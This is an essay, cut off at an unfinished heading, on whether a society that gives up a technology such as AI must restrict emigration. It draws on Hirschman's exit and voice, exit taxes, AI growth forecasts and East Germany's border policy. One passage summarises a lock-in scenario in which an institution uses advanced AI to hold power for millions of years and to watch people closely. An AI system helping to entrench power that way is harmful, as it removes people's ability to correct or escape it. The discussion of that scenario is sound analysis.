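# Does lasting technological restraint require limits on leaving?

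## What restraint, exit and voice mean

Technological restraint is a society's decision not to develop or use a technology that it could. Governments have made such decisions about weapons, power stations, crops and medical procedures, some out of fear of accidents and some on moral or religious grounds. Where the technology would have made people richer, restraint means giving up that wealth. If neighbouring countries keep using the technology, people will see higher wages, better returns on capital and more interesting work for specialists across the border. Some will then want to leave, and if enough of them go, the society may have to drop the ban or make leaving harder. But it might also keep both the ban and an open border for a long time, perhaps for good, depending largely on which technology it gives up, who wants to go and what they take with them.

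### Bans kept alone and bans kept by all

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on whether the world could hold back advanced AI, Matthijs Maas describes restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. He lists many possible cases. Tokugawa Japan banned firearms for 250 years. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The Soviet Union dropped OGAS, an early plan for a kind of internet, and the United States gave up a plan to secure its radio communications by putting half a billion copper needles in orbit.

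Not everything on the list is restraint in the strict sense. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, so society never decided to forgo them. The word "could" in the definition is also hard to apply, because decades later a technology that a state gave up on principle looks much like one that would never have worked. Maas thinks observers too readily assume the technology was never viable, and so underestimate how common restraint has been.

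The list is weak evidence about emigration. Hardly anyone leaves a country because its government declined to build a weapon like the ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller once planned. Maas observes that countries seem to have found it easier to hold back alone when a technology took long to develop, had an uncertain payoff and offered no profitable uses along the way. Ordinary residents lose least by going without such technologies. Maas adds that AI has these features weakly or not at all.

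A person's reasons to leave depend partly on whether one country bans a technology or every country does. If only one does, the technology and the income it brings may be available in a neighbouring country. A worldwide ban removes that reason to emigrate, unless some country cheats. In a Verfassungsblog essay, Maas answers sceptics who doubt that either kind of ban can work. They argue that a country acting alone gives up too great an advantage, and that a worldwide ban is hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce. They worry that less scrupulous developers elsewhere will take the lead. A separate weakness of a lone ban is that the country's own residents may leave.

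### Three people who want to leave

Suppose one country bans a technology that its neighbours use in their factories and hospitals. A nurse there earns less than he would across the border. He owns little and knows no secrets, and his leaving would barely affect the country. If thousands of nurses leave, the patients who stay behind suffer. Economists use the term "brain drain" for emigration of skilled people on a scale that harms those who stay.

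A factory owner in the same country has competitors abroad who produce more cheaply with the banned machines. She wants to move her firm's capital to a country that allows the machines, and she can do so without emigrating herself. Capital flight occurs when many owners expect losses and quickly send their money abroad.

The third is a researcher who knows how to build the banned technology. Her departure costs the country the taxes on one salary. It may also give a foreign laboratory the knowledge it needs to finish a design, and if the technology's danger crosses borders, the people she leaves behind are then exposed to what they voted to ban. A single researcher's departure can be enough to cause this harm, while the harm from losing nurses or capital depends on how many nurses or how much capital leaves.

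### Decline, exit and voice

The usual vocabulary for such cases comes from *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman. He knew the subject at first hand, having fled Germany in the spring of 1933, aged 17, as his biographer Jeremy Adelman recounts in *Listen Closely*. He went to Stanford to write the book after a professional embarrassment. On a study trip to Nigeria, he had filled his notes with farmers' and merchants' complaints but still drawn hopeful conclusions, and the country then fell into civil war.

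Hirschman's theory starts with a firm, school or state that gets worse, for whatever reason. Members who notice can leave, which he calls exit, or try to change the organisation from within by complaint, protest or vote, which he calls voice. A customer can exit simply by going elsewhere, but the managers who see sales fall do not learn why. Voice takes time and may achieve nothing, but the people in charge learn from it what is wrong. Either can lead to a recovery if the leaders are paying attention and the losses do not come too fast.

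Easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to be both the first to leave and the loudest complainers. Hirschman's examples were the Nigerian railways and American public schools. The state kept funding the railways, so losing freight to lorries did not push managers to improve, and the shippers who might have forced them to by complaining had left. Spokesmen for poor regions such as Italy's South and Brazil's Northeast similarly complained that emigration was a "hemorrhage" of their best talent. In a country that restrains technology, the nurse who would have organised the ward and written to the minister may also be among the first to leave.

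Some evidence for this comes from outside Hirschman's own cases. In *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, Beard, Macher and Mayo show that competition could in theory either increase or reduce complaints. In a large dataset on local telephone service in the United States, they find considerable support for Hirschman's conjecture. But a customer who changes telephone company gives up almost nothing, so the finding applies only loosely to emigration.

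Loyalty is the attachment that makes people put off leaving even when they would be better off elsewhere. In the meantime they often speak up, and may work hard for improvement. Hirschman thought Americans were an extreme case. In his view, most found leaving the country unthinkable, so they suppressed their doubts for a long time, and when they no longer could, they used voice with unusual force to make the country live up to its image. Adelman calls loyalty the weakest of the three concepts, more a default setting than a choice. It may still be the most important of the three for a society that restrains a technology, since people who believe in the ban will put up with a good deal for it.

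Exit can also suit the rulers. Eight years after the book, Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, pointed out that the ships to America carried many actual or potential socialists, anarchists and reformers. He cited a study of Italy before the First World War in which more emigration went with a lower socialist vote. Authoritarian governments understood this well enough to deport their opponents. Hirschman also offered a more surprising conjecture: with many of the discontented gone, European governments may have found it safer to extend the vote to those who remained. (In 1993 he revised the idea that exit and voice work against each other, after East Germany had collapsed under both at once.)

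Hirschman's theory needs adjusting for technological restraint because it treats decline as a fault and recovery as the cure. In a restraining society, people accepted some of the decline when they agreed to the ban, and the quickest way to recover would be to repeal it. If the nurse stays and uses his voice, it may be to call for repeal. An open border could therefore help a ban last by letting its strongest opponents leave, so that the remaining electorate supports it. How well this works depends on who the opponents are, because a country can manage without many discontented citizens but not without most of its doctors.

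### Why states may improve conditions instead of closing the border

Hirschman's 1978 article begins with the Nambikuara of central Brazil, who had no state. Families who found a chief too demanding joined another band, and bands formed and dissolved within months. Hirschman argued that no state or other large political organisation can exist where people can leave with almost no difficulty or loss and routinely do. Emigration is much harder than that for most people, even with an open border, so his argument does not by itself justify restricting exit.

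Money can leave a country much more easily than people can. In the eighteenth century Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange, a paper claim that let merchants send wealth abroad without a trace, because it forced rulers to govern more wisely than they had intended. Hirschman thought this mobility had since become a menace. Owners of capital now sent it abroad when a government planned to tax the rich or share out growth more evenly, and the threat alone could block a reform or make it costlier. Large countries suffered less, since their capitalists felt they had nowhere else to go and tried to influence public opinion and policy instead. On this reasoning, the factory owner can fight the ban in ways the nurse cannot. In a small country the owner can threaten to take her money out, and in a large one she is more likely to hire lobbyists.

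Hirschman then compared how Ireland and East Germany responded to emigration that alarmed their leaders. Between 1956 and 1961 about 15 of every 1,000 Irish residents emigrated each year, the highest rate in a century, mostly from the countryside to British cities. Politicians stopped calling emigration a safety valve and began to talk of a dying country. In 1958 they adopted, unopposed, a national plan to develop the economy and keep people at home. East Germany responded to a similar outflow of people to West Germany by building the Berlin Wall in 1961. The Irish plan attracted foreign capital and industry, and emigration fell considerably in the 1960s. Hirschman left open how much of the fall was due to Ireland's own efforts, because the British economy was also weakening and needed fewer workers.

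The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, treats the Irish kind of response as a bargain. Exit causes losses that leaders can prevent by choosing a better policy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the nurse would gain 10 by leaving and the country would lose 30. Any concession worth between 10 and 30 keeps him at home and leaves both sides better off than if he had gone, with a combined gain of 20 to divide. If nurses have no say in policy, the government can offer barely more than 10 and keep the rest. If they have organised, which also takes resources, they can claim a share of the 20. However, a restraining government has already ruled out one concession, which may be the one that the nurse and the factory owner want most.

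Hirschman suggested that a country could also offer public goods, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. His examples were national prestige, a fairly equal distribution of income, a long record of staying out of wars, and secure civil liberties. Each country might specialise in a different one, and citizens with a little loyalty would prize whatever their own country did best. He added "understood complexity", the pleasure of knowing one's way around a place that baffles foreigners. That knowledge is no use abroad. When he lived in Colombia, people explained puzzling events to him by saying, with evident satisfaction, that theirs was a very odd country.

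He did not fully trust this solution, and called it "perhaps too beautiful to be real". One country may lead in wealth, power and education together, and its standards may spread until people elsewhere judge their own country by them. A restraining country beside a rich neighbour that uses the technology is in that position. Its ban may itself be a public good, but whether that keeps anyone at home depends on how far the danger reaches. If the technology poisons rivers or explodes near towns, people who emigrate give up the safety that the ban provides. But if it endangers the whole world, they are as safe abroad as at home, and the ban gives them no selfish reason to stay.

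### Exit restrictions, from mild to severe

A range of exit restrictions lies between Ireland's response and East Germany's. These are state measures that forbid leaving, delay it or make it costly. A general exit restriction covers the whole population, as the Berlin Wall did. A targeted one covers named people or occupations, usually because of what they know. The list below runs roughly from mild to severe.

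| Measure | Effect on the person leaving | Hits hardest | Use in liberal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost benefits | Gives up health care, welfare payments or other rights that depend on residence | Nurse | Nearly all |
| Exit tax | Owes tax because of the move, usually on gains not yet turned into cash | Factory owner | A sizeable minority |
| Notice period | Must wait weeks or months before going | Nurse, researcher | Common for leaving a job, rare for leaving a country |
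| Capital control | May go, but must leave money behind or pay to move it | Factory owner | Mainly in financial crises |
| Travel permit for some occupations | Must ask the state before going abroad | Researcher | Rare, mainly for people with state secrets |
| Closed border | Cannot go without the state's consent | Everyone | Very rare, and temporary, as in Australia during the Covid-19 pandemic |

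Most liberal states, then, already use the mildest measure and enforce notice periods in employment contracts, though few people would think of either as a restriction on emigration. Exit taxes are a more deliberate restriction, and they are spreading. IMI's *The 17 Countries With Exit Taxes*, a guide from the trade press on migration by the wealthy, explains that the government treats a person's assets as sold on the day they stop being a tax resident and taxes the profit they would have made. Belgium became the seventeenth country with an exit tax on 1 January 2026, with a rate of 10% on financial assets. In November 2026 Italy's government proposed a rate of 26% for people with more than 800,000 euros in assets, according to a Ukrainian news report, 24 Канал's *Стягнуть 26%*. Sweden charges nothing on departure, but former residents owe 30% on gains from assets they acquired while living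 there if they sell within ten years of leaving, according to Crowdfund Insider's *EU Looks at Exit Taxes that May Deter Wealth Migration* (2026).

If the factory owner's shares have risen by 10 million euros, then ignoring allowances, she would owe 1 million on leaving Belgium and 2.6 million on leaving Italy under the proposal. She could leave Sweden without paying, but would owe 3 million if she sold in the ninth year. Governments defend such charges as a way to tax wealth that grew at home, but they are also meant to deter people from leaving. Bloomberg Tax's *Wealthy Europeans Lured by Tax Havens Face Surge in Exit Charges* (2025) describes high-tax European states using them to slow the departure of rich residents.

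Whether exit taxes keep people at home is uncertain. A report summarised by Crowdfund Insider found few studies of how individuals react to them. It also mentions, as an anecdote, that fewer people left Sweden after the country repealed its wealth tax in 2007. If true, this favours Ireland's method over any charge on leaving. Human rights law recognises a right to leave any country, including one's own, and the most severe measures in the table are the hardest to reconcile with it. Severity also depends on the person. A steep exit tax may stop the factory owner but not affect the nurse, who has no shares. It would not hold the researcher either, because a tax office cannot treat knowledge, the researcher's most valuable possession, as sold.

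## The argument that restraint leads to closed borders

Concessions, exit taxes and loyalty may hold a society that restrains technology together for a decade or two. The case for closing the border mostly concerns what happens later if the neighbours' technological lead keeps growing. It has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A society that gives up a powerful technology falls behind outsiders who use it, in income, health or power.
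2. The gap draws people and capital away.
3. Their loss weakens the society or its commitment to restraint.
4. Milder measures, such as better public services or a modest exit tax, cannot stop the losses.
5. So restraint that lasts needs exit restrictions severe enough to keep people and capital in.

If each of the four premises is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. The premises can also hold to different degrees, since a small gap draws few people away and most countries can lose a few people every year indefinitely.

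### Why competition may work against those who hold back

The broadest support for the argument comes from the history of competition between societies. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks whether rivalry could push the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, and thinks it has done so before. Farming feeds more people from the same land than foraging. Farming societies therefore grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers over territory, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers. Over thousands of years, the foragers moved away, died or took up farming.

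Assadi sees three ways to stop such a process. A world government could ban the advantageous practice, many states could agree to forgo it, or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could safely ignore its rivals. For example, some Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean still forage, perhaps because farmers could not reach them until ocean navigation improved. Assadi multiplies the chances that each of the three fails to appear. If each has a 30% chance of appearing when the others fail, this gives 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or a chance of at least 34% that competition decides the future.

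Even a society whose defences keep out every army may lose its people if they are free to leave. But Assadi's farmers won by taking land, which a ban on emigration would not have prevented. Such a ban might have kept a band of foragers together, but only until the farmers arrived.

There is also a good deal of evidence, some of it from Assadi, that societies can exercise restraint for a long time. Many countries restrict civilian nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would probably make those countries more competitive. Political constitutions and religious customs last for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. Assadi suspects that societies' freedom to make such choices is temporary. They have it now because people live far above subsistence and technology changes too quickly for competition to weed out inefficient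 institutions. If growth ended and population caught up with resources, societies would have less room for costly choices. This is a reason to doubt that restraint can last many centuries, but it has little bearing on the next fifty years.

### How fast a gap could open

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restraining society grows by 1% a year and its neighbours by 3%, starting from the same income. After *t* years the neighbours are (1.03/1.01)^*t* times as rich, or about twice as rich after 35 years and four times after 70. If they grew by 10% instead, they would be 2.3 times as rich after 10 years.

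Forecasts about AI give some idea of which growth rates are plausible for a powerful technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a survey from June and July 2026. The median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The median expert also saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Economists expected less in the institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, where their median forecast for American growth in 2050 was 3.5% with rapid progress and 2.5% overall.

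The table shows the gaps these rates would produce. The gaps are rough estimates, because the calculation holds each rate constant from the start and treats growth in output as growth in income per person.

| Case | Growth inside | Growth outside | Income ratio after 10 years | Income ratio after 35 years | Years until outsiders are twice as rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, slower | 1% | 3% | 1.2 | 2.0 | 35 |
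| Invented, faster | 1% | 10% | 2.3 | 20 | 8 |
| Economists, rapid AI | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 71 |
| AI experts, rapid AI | 2% | 5% | 1.3 | 2.8 | 24 |
| AI experts, one-in-ten chance | 2% | 10% | 2.1 | 14 | 9 |

By the economists' estimates, a country that restrained technology would have most of a lifetime before its neighbours were twice as rich. The economists gave rapid progress by 2030 only a 14% chance. In the experts' one-in-ten case, the neighbours would be twice as rich in less than a decade.

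The gap could be in lifespan or power instead of money. The AI experts expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15% and took it from the political margins to a leading military position. However, power is not always proportional to income. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but with nuclear weapons and artillery in range of Seoul, it has far more than a twentieth of the influence.

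These forecasts probably overstate what one country would lose by banning a technology. They compare a world of rapid progress with a world of slow progress, but a country that held back alone could still trade with neighbours that did not. It could buy medicines they discovered and machines they built with the banned technology, unless its ban also covered such products. How far the country fell behind would therefore depend partly on how broad its ban was.

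### Whether people would follow the gap

Several small Pacific states show how many people can leave when a much richer country lets them in. None of them gave up a technology, so they are evidence only of how a gap in wealth draws people away. Citizens of Micronesia and the Marshall Islands may live and work in the United States. Micronesia lost 26% of its population between 2010 and 2023 and the Marshall Islands lost 20% between 2011 and 2021, according to *Compacts of Free Association* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Officials told GAO that the departures had worsened shortages of skilled labour. The Cook Islands have about 17,000 residents, while more than 80,000 Cook Islanders live in New Zealand, according to Gilling's *The exception* (2026).

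Other islands with the same freedom have kept their people. Palau's citizens may also move to the United States, but its population stayed at around 17,500 between 2012 and 2020. Officials there credited a stronger economy and tourism, according to Island Times' *Population loss strains Micronesia, Marshall Islands economies*. New Caledonians hold French passports and could settle in metropolitan France, but Gilling treats them as an exception because they do not migrate there the way Cook Islanders migrate to New Zealand. Evidently, a gap and the freedom to leave are not enough to empty a country.

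Most people who want to emigrate need another country to admit them. Hirschman argued that few countries had been in the position of Ireland or East Germany partly because other states regulated entry. If neighbouring countries admit only a few thousand nurses a year, the restraining society loses only that many, whatever the difference in wages. Its government cannot rely on these limits, because rich countries short of nurses may recruit them.

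Capital faces fewer barriers to leaving a country than people do. Adam Smith, whom Hirschman quotes, thought that removing capital ended the industry it had supported. When a factory owner moves her capital abroad, her workers lose their jobs even if none of them wanted to leave.

### When departures cause more departures

The job losses may persuade some of those workers to go too. Others may follow relatives who can now offer them a sofa and an introduction to an employer. Suppose that each departure causes *b* further departures. A first wave *W* then leads to a second of *bW*, a third of *b*²*W* and so on, and if *b* is below 1 the total is

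*W* + *bW* + *b*²*W* + … = *W*/(1 − *b*).

A first wave of 5% of the population grows to 10% if *b* is 0.5, 25% if *b* is 0.8, and 50% if *b* is 0.9. If *b* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and in the model people keep leaving until nobody is left. A government could easily misjudge its position, because *b* is hard to measure and a small error matters a great deal when *b* is close to 1.

An East German government report seemed to put the figure above that threshold, finding that every exit the government allowed produced "one or two new applicants". Lueders (2025), in *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain*, cites the report and finds a similar pattern after East Germany let more people leave in 1984. In later years, residents of the counties that had lost the most people became more likely to try to cross the border illegally.

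However, applying to leave is not the same as leaving, and the exit restrictions themselves caused some of the effect. East Germans had noticed that the state tended to let troublemakers go, so some made trouble to get a visa, which nobody needs to do when the border is open. The other cause Lueders identifies, family and friends abroad who make the next move easier, would also operate in a free country.

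Scandinavia offers a longer test with almost no restrictions. *Those Who Stayed* (Knudsen 2019) reports that emigration between 1850 and 1920 came to about 38% of the population in Norway and 26% in Sweden. Emigration did lead to more emigration, because as more Scandinavians settled abroad, people with stronger attachments at home began to join them. But the outflow peaked in the 1880s and then declined. *b* does not stay constant, since those most eager to go leave early and economies at home and abroad change. Both countries had more inhabitants in 1920 than in 1850 because births outnumbered deaths and departures together, but a society with today's low birth rates could not replace such losses.

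### How departures change support for the ban

A shrinking population may still become more united behind the ban, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60% of voters support the ban and 40% oppose it. If a quarter of the opponents emigrate, 90 of every 100 voters remain, and the 60 supporters make up 67% of them.

Some authoritarian governments have tried to produce this effect. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* (Michel, Miller and Peters, 2023) examined more than 500 randomly chosen applications to leave East Germany. It found that the regime was more likely to approve people who had actively opposed it, although it also punished many of them for applying.

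The sorting can also affect attitudes unrelated to the ban. Knudsen measured individualism by how rare a child's first name was, on the theory that parents who pick unusual names care less about fitting in. Children from such households were more likely to emigrate when they grew up. *Those Who Stayed* (Knudsen 2021), a later version of the study that covers 1.5 million emigrants and 10 million stayers, finds that places that lost many individualists are more collectivist today. People who value conformity may be easier to unite behind a shared sacrifice, though Knudsen did not test that.

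The calculation leaves out how emigration affects those who stay. In Sweden, the departure of 100 people from a municipality raises the vote share of the radical-right Sweden Democrats by about half a percentage point, according to *Emigration and Radical Right Populism*, by Dancygier, Dehdari and colleagues. This is partly because the party's supporters move away less often. But its share also rose in neighbourhoods whose own population held steady while the surrounding municipality shrank. Residents there were less satisfied with public services and often blamed the Social Democrats, the party they had traditionally supported. One Social Democratic official complained that potholes were winning votes for the Sweden Democrats.

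If voters in a restraining society blamed the ban in the same way, they could undo the gain from sorting. If a quarter of the 60 remaining supporters turned against it, only 45 of the 90 would still be in favour, exactly half. The political effect of emigration also depends on why people leave. *Exit and Voice*, a study of Germany from 1848 to 1933, finds that emigration after the failed revolutions of 1848 affected German politics for generations, while earlier and later waves, which had economic motives, did not. People who leave a restraining society for higher wages may hold much the same views on the ban as those who stay, in which case the society would lose its nurses without gaining a firmer majority for the ban.

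### What concessions can buy

The premise that milder measures must fail is the hardest of the four to defend. Ireland's plan and Gehlbach's bargain with the nurse suggest that concessions can keep people at home, so a defender has to show that concessions stop working as the gap grows.

Suppose that language, family and loyalty keep the nurse at home until outsiders earn 1.6 times as much as he does. If incomes grow by 1% a year inside and 3% outside, that happens after 24 years. A concession that raises the threshold to twice his income keeps him for 35 years, which is 11 years longer. If outside incomes grow by 10% a year, the same concession keeps him less than three years longer. A fixed concession only delays his departure, so to keep him the government would have to fund ever larger concessions from an economy that falls further behind each year.

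This assumes that the nurse responds to the ratio of the two incomes, which may be wrong. People tend to value extra money less the more they have. Assadi, discussing whether wealth makes people more willing to compromise, mentions evidence that satisfaction often rises even more slowly than the logarithm of income. If so, the pull to leave may eventually weaken even as the ratio keeps growing.

For example, suppose satisfaction equals −1/income, and incomes at home and abroad are both 1 when the ban begins. Doubling the nurse's income would then be worth 0.5 to him. If incomes grow by 1% a year at home and 3% abroad, his gain from leaving is 0.35 after 35 years. It peaks at 0.38 after about 55 years and falls to 0.32 after a century, when outsiders are seven times as rich. By then he is comfortable at home, and the additional luxuries abroad would add little to his satisfaction. On these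 assumptions, a concession that is enough to keep him at home through the peak will also be enough afterwards.

The AI experts' other forecasts point in the same direction. They expected average life satisfaction worldwide to stay almost flat, at 5.5 to 5.6 out of 10 in 2040, even with rapid progress. Still, people may move for a higher income that does not make them happier, and they may judge their income by what their neighbours earn. Health also differs from luxuries. If the nurse's daughter has a disease that only foreign hospitals can cure, his rising income does not make the cure matter less. A restraining society that wants to keep its border open would do well to import medicine first.

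Even if all the milder measures fail, it does not quite follow that restraint requires a closed border. Closing the border keeps people in but leaves the society as poor and weak beside its neighbours as before, and residents who can no longer leave may fight harder for repeal. The people who remain after others leave might also be able to keep the ban going, provided that they can still staff their hospitals and defend themselves. Only 4% of democracies restrict their citizens' foreign travel or emigration in any way, compared with about 79% of autocracies, according to figures that Lueders cites. A democracy that closed its border to protect a ban might not remain a democracy for long.

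### Two reasons for blocking exit

The argument so far has been about keeping the society viable, which depends on how many people leave and what work they do. Michel and colleagues found that East Germany followed this reasoning when it let pensioners leave more readily than professionals. A government with this aim does not need to stop everyone from leaving. If it persuades half of the departing nurses to stay, it roughly halves the shortage, and it can stop there if the hospitals are coping.

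The other reason to stop people from leaving is to keep dangerous knowledge from being used abroad. Since a single researcher can do the harm, stopping only some of them is worth much less here. Suppose that 1,000 people know how to build a banned technology, and that each of them, if free to leave, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the knowledge to someone who uses it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Stopping half of them from leaving reduces it only to 39%. To get it down to 1%, the state has to hold back all but ten, and also stop those who stay from sending the knowledge abroad by other means.

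Either reason can apply without the other. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) considers an institution with unchallenged military and economic power that uses advanced AI to pursue fixed goals for millions of years. AI systems could do all the work it needs, so it would lose little if people left, but it would be concerned about what they could do once outside. It might therefore watch them closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, or from settling parts of space beyond its control.

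The two reasons also call for different exit restrictions. A state that wants to protect its viability may be tempted to restrict exit for everyone, or for large professions such as nursing. Protecting dangerous knowledge requires restricting only the few people who have it, but much more strictly.

The two cases depend on different assumptions about the neighbours. The nurse wants to leave because the neighbours already use the banned technology and have grown rich from it. The researcher's departure is dangerous only if the neighbours still lack something she knows. Holding her back protects nobody if they already have the whole technology, and the nurse has no such reason to leave if they have none of it. A society faces both problems at once mainly when its neighbours profit from an early version of the technology and its own experts know how to build a more dangerous one.

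## East Germany's open border, compared with the Baltic states

East Germany is the best-known case of a state that closed its border because too many people were leaving. It did not practise technological restraint. Its leaders wanted to overtake West Germany in output and consumption, and the country fell behind for other reasons. The case therefore shows what a government may do when its people leave for a richer neighbour, but not whether a ban on a technology would make so many want to leave. Latvia and Lithuania, which did not give up a technology either, lost people on a similar scale after 1990 and kept their borders open.

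### How many left East Germany, and who they were

The Soviet Union occupied eastern Germany in 1945. In 1949 its zone became the German Democratic Republic, ruled by a communist party, the SED. About 2.7 million people went west between 1949 and August 1961, according to German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of sources. The table shows how many West Germany registered each year.

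| Year | Arrivals registered in the West | What changed in East Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 (from September) | 129,000 | State founded in October |
| 1950 | 198,000 | |
| 1951 | 166,000 | |
| 1952 | 182,000 | Border with West Germany closed in May, forced pace of socialism from July |
| 1953 | 331,000 | Concessions from June |
| 1954 | 184,000 | Concessions end in April |
| 1955 | 253,000 | |
| 1956 | 279,000 | |
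| 1957 | 262,000 | New passport law in December |
| 1958 | 204,000 | New drive for socialism from July |
| 1959 | 144,000 | |
| 1960 | 199,000 | Collectivisation of farms completed |
| 1961 (to mid-August) | 155,000 | Berlin border closed on 13 August |

Estimates of how many people left East Germany differ mainly because they start at different dates. In *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) add an estimated 875,000 departures up to 1949 to 2.75 million between September 1950 and December 1961. The total is about 3.6 million, or a fifth of the 18 million people who lived in the Soviet zone in 1946. The commonly cited figure of 3.5 million since 1945 also includes the early years, for which the records are poor.

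Official counts of how many people left East Germany differed even for the same period. In *Republikflucht* (2006), titled after the official term for "flight from the republic", van Melis and Bispinck report that East German police and statisticians disagreed by more than 8,000 people over the first quarter of 1952. When a person disappeared, some officials recorded him as a refugee, while others assumed he had moved within the country. In one year of the mid-1950s, the East German statistical office counted 364,000 departures, more than West Germany registered in any year. Many of those who left presumably never reported to a reception centre.

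All these figures count people who left East Germany, without subtracting those who moved there. About half a million people moved from west to east before 1961, according to Becker and colleagues, so the net loss was nearer to three million. Van Melis and Bispinck cite research that two-thirds of west-to-east migrants were East Germans coming home.

Most of the adults who left had ordinary jobs. Workers in industry and manufacturing made up about a fifth of the refugees throughout, and children and school pupils another fifth, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Occupational Breakdown of Refugee Movement in Percentages (1952–1961)*. People in technical occupations made up only 1.9% up to 1957 and 2.9% in early 1961. The young left in disproportionate numbers, but the share of pensioners also grew, from 4.4% to 8.4%.

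Becker and colleagues call the fifth who left "selective". They use a West German survey from 1971 to compare early arrivals from the east with people who had always lived in the West. About 61% of the arrivals had more than basic schooling, compared with 39% of the locals, and they were more often white-collar workers, civil servants or self-employed. This comparison with West Germans is only indirect evidence of how the emigrants differed from the East Germans who stayed. But Bruno Gleitze, a statistician at the time, had the same impression, and likened the Soviet zone to a sieve that held back the old, the sick and the single.

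### What the government tried before the Wall

At first the party hardly minded emigration, which eased the shortage of food and housing and removed landowners and political opponents. The 1949 constitution gave every citizen the right to emigrate. Van Melis and Bispinck date the party's change of mind to late 1951 and 1952, when police began to count departures systematically and party leaders worried about losing scientists, engineers and doctors.

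**Closing the western border.** In May 1952 the East German government sealed the long border with West Germany and began to deport families it distrusted from the border strip. Up to half of the families due to be deported fled first. Applications for admission to West Germany rose from 9,793 in May to 16,883 in June and stayed high. People could still leave through Berlin, where almost anyone could reach the western half of the city on foot, by bicycle or by suburban train.

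The effect of this closure is hard to isolate because in July the party also set out to build socialism faster. It pushed farmers into collectives, favoured heavy industry over consumer goods and jailed people for minor economic offences. It also ordered local councils to seize the homes of those who fled. Departures peaked in the first half of 1953.

Moscow saw the exodus as a sign that East German policy was wrong. According to *Research in Former Soviet and East German Archives on the Cold War* (Harrison, 1998), the Soviet proposal to slow down came from the foreign ministry, which wrote many drafts of it in May 1953. In June the SED gave way and announced a "New Course". It offered returning farmers their land back, relaxed its campaigns against churches and small businesses, and repealed the rule on confiscating refugees' property.

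Departures fell within weeks, from 40,381 in June 1953 to 17,260 in July and 14,682 in August. They fell even though Soviet tanks had crushed a workers' uprising on 17 June and many arrests followed. The number of farmers who fled was 90% lower in the second half of the year than in the first. The government had also made it much easier to visit the West, approving about 1.08 million private trips in the second half of the year, compared with 7,840 in the first. The police chief suspected that many travellers used their passes to emigrate, but total departures still fell.

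The number of workers who fled rose by over 7% in 1954, while the number of farmers who fled fell from 11,613 to 2,389 and the number of craftsmen halved. The New Course had at first left in place an unpopular increase in workers' production quotas, and people seem to have reacted to the policies that affected them in particular. The party announced the end of the New Course in April 1954 and returned to heavy industry, and departures climbed again in 1955 and 1956.

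**Privileges for professionals.** From 1952 the state offered scientists, engineers and doctors individual contracts with higher pay, and planned better food and housing for them. Many doctors did not leave until late in the decade, which suggests that the privileges delayed them. Between 1957 and 1958, total departures fell by about a third, but departures of doctors and scientists doubled. The party had begun to remake universities and schools along socialist lines. In the first half of 1958, 224 university teachers and researchers fled, compared with 53 a year earlier. In September the party ordered a gentler approach to them.

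People with no special contract could bargain too. Van Melis and Bispinck cite research on East Germans who won favours by hinting that they might move west. They also quote the view that the open border restrained the party's zeal even in the harshest years. The possibility of leaving therefore protected people who stayed, a benefit that a count of departures leaves out.

**The passport law.** In December 1957 the government made it a crime in itself, punishable by up to three years in prison, to leave for West Germany without permission or to prepare to do so. Police opened 1,095 investigations in the first two months. That December, officials also refused 38.9% of requests to visit the West, up from 0.1% in the first quarter of the year. Departures fell in 1958 and again in 1959, to little more than half the 1957 level.

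Van Melis and Bispinck attribute much of this fall to repression, but life was also getting easier. By official figures, industrial output was growing by 8% to 12% a year, and the rationing of meat, fat and sugar ended in 1958. The law may have deterred workers more than the professionals the state most wanted to keep, since professionals left in greater numbers in 1958.

**Policing the way to Berlin.** A new drive to collectivise farms and take over private firms followed, and departures rose by about 40% in 1960. Police searched trains and cars heading for Berlin and claimed to have stopped more than 10,000 people within a few months. To arouse less suspicion, people from Saxony and Thuringia, in the south, took a holiday on the northern coast and bought a return ticket that ran through Berlin. The secret police also placed an agent in the main refugee centre in West Berlin, who asked new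 arrivals who else was planning to leave. He betrayed at least 650 people, but more than that left on a single day in July 1961.

By then the controls were severe. American diplomats reported in early August 1961 that police were taking almost all males between 12 and 35 off trains to East Berlin, according to the National Security Archive's *The Berlin Wall, Fifty Years Ago* (2011), a set of declassified documents. Over 1,100 people a day still reached the West in July, and more than 1,600 registered on 9 August. The CIA's Berlin station attributed much of the rush to East Germans' fear of losing their "last chance to escape", because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was threatening to sign a treaty that might cut off West Berlin.

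Such a rush is a problem for any government that hopes to keep exit restrictions in reserve. If people expect restrictions, those who might have left within the next ten years have a reason to leave this month. The departures then seem to prove that the restrictions were necessary, although the expectation of restrictions caused some of the departures.

### How the leaders explained their losses

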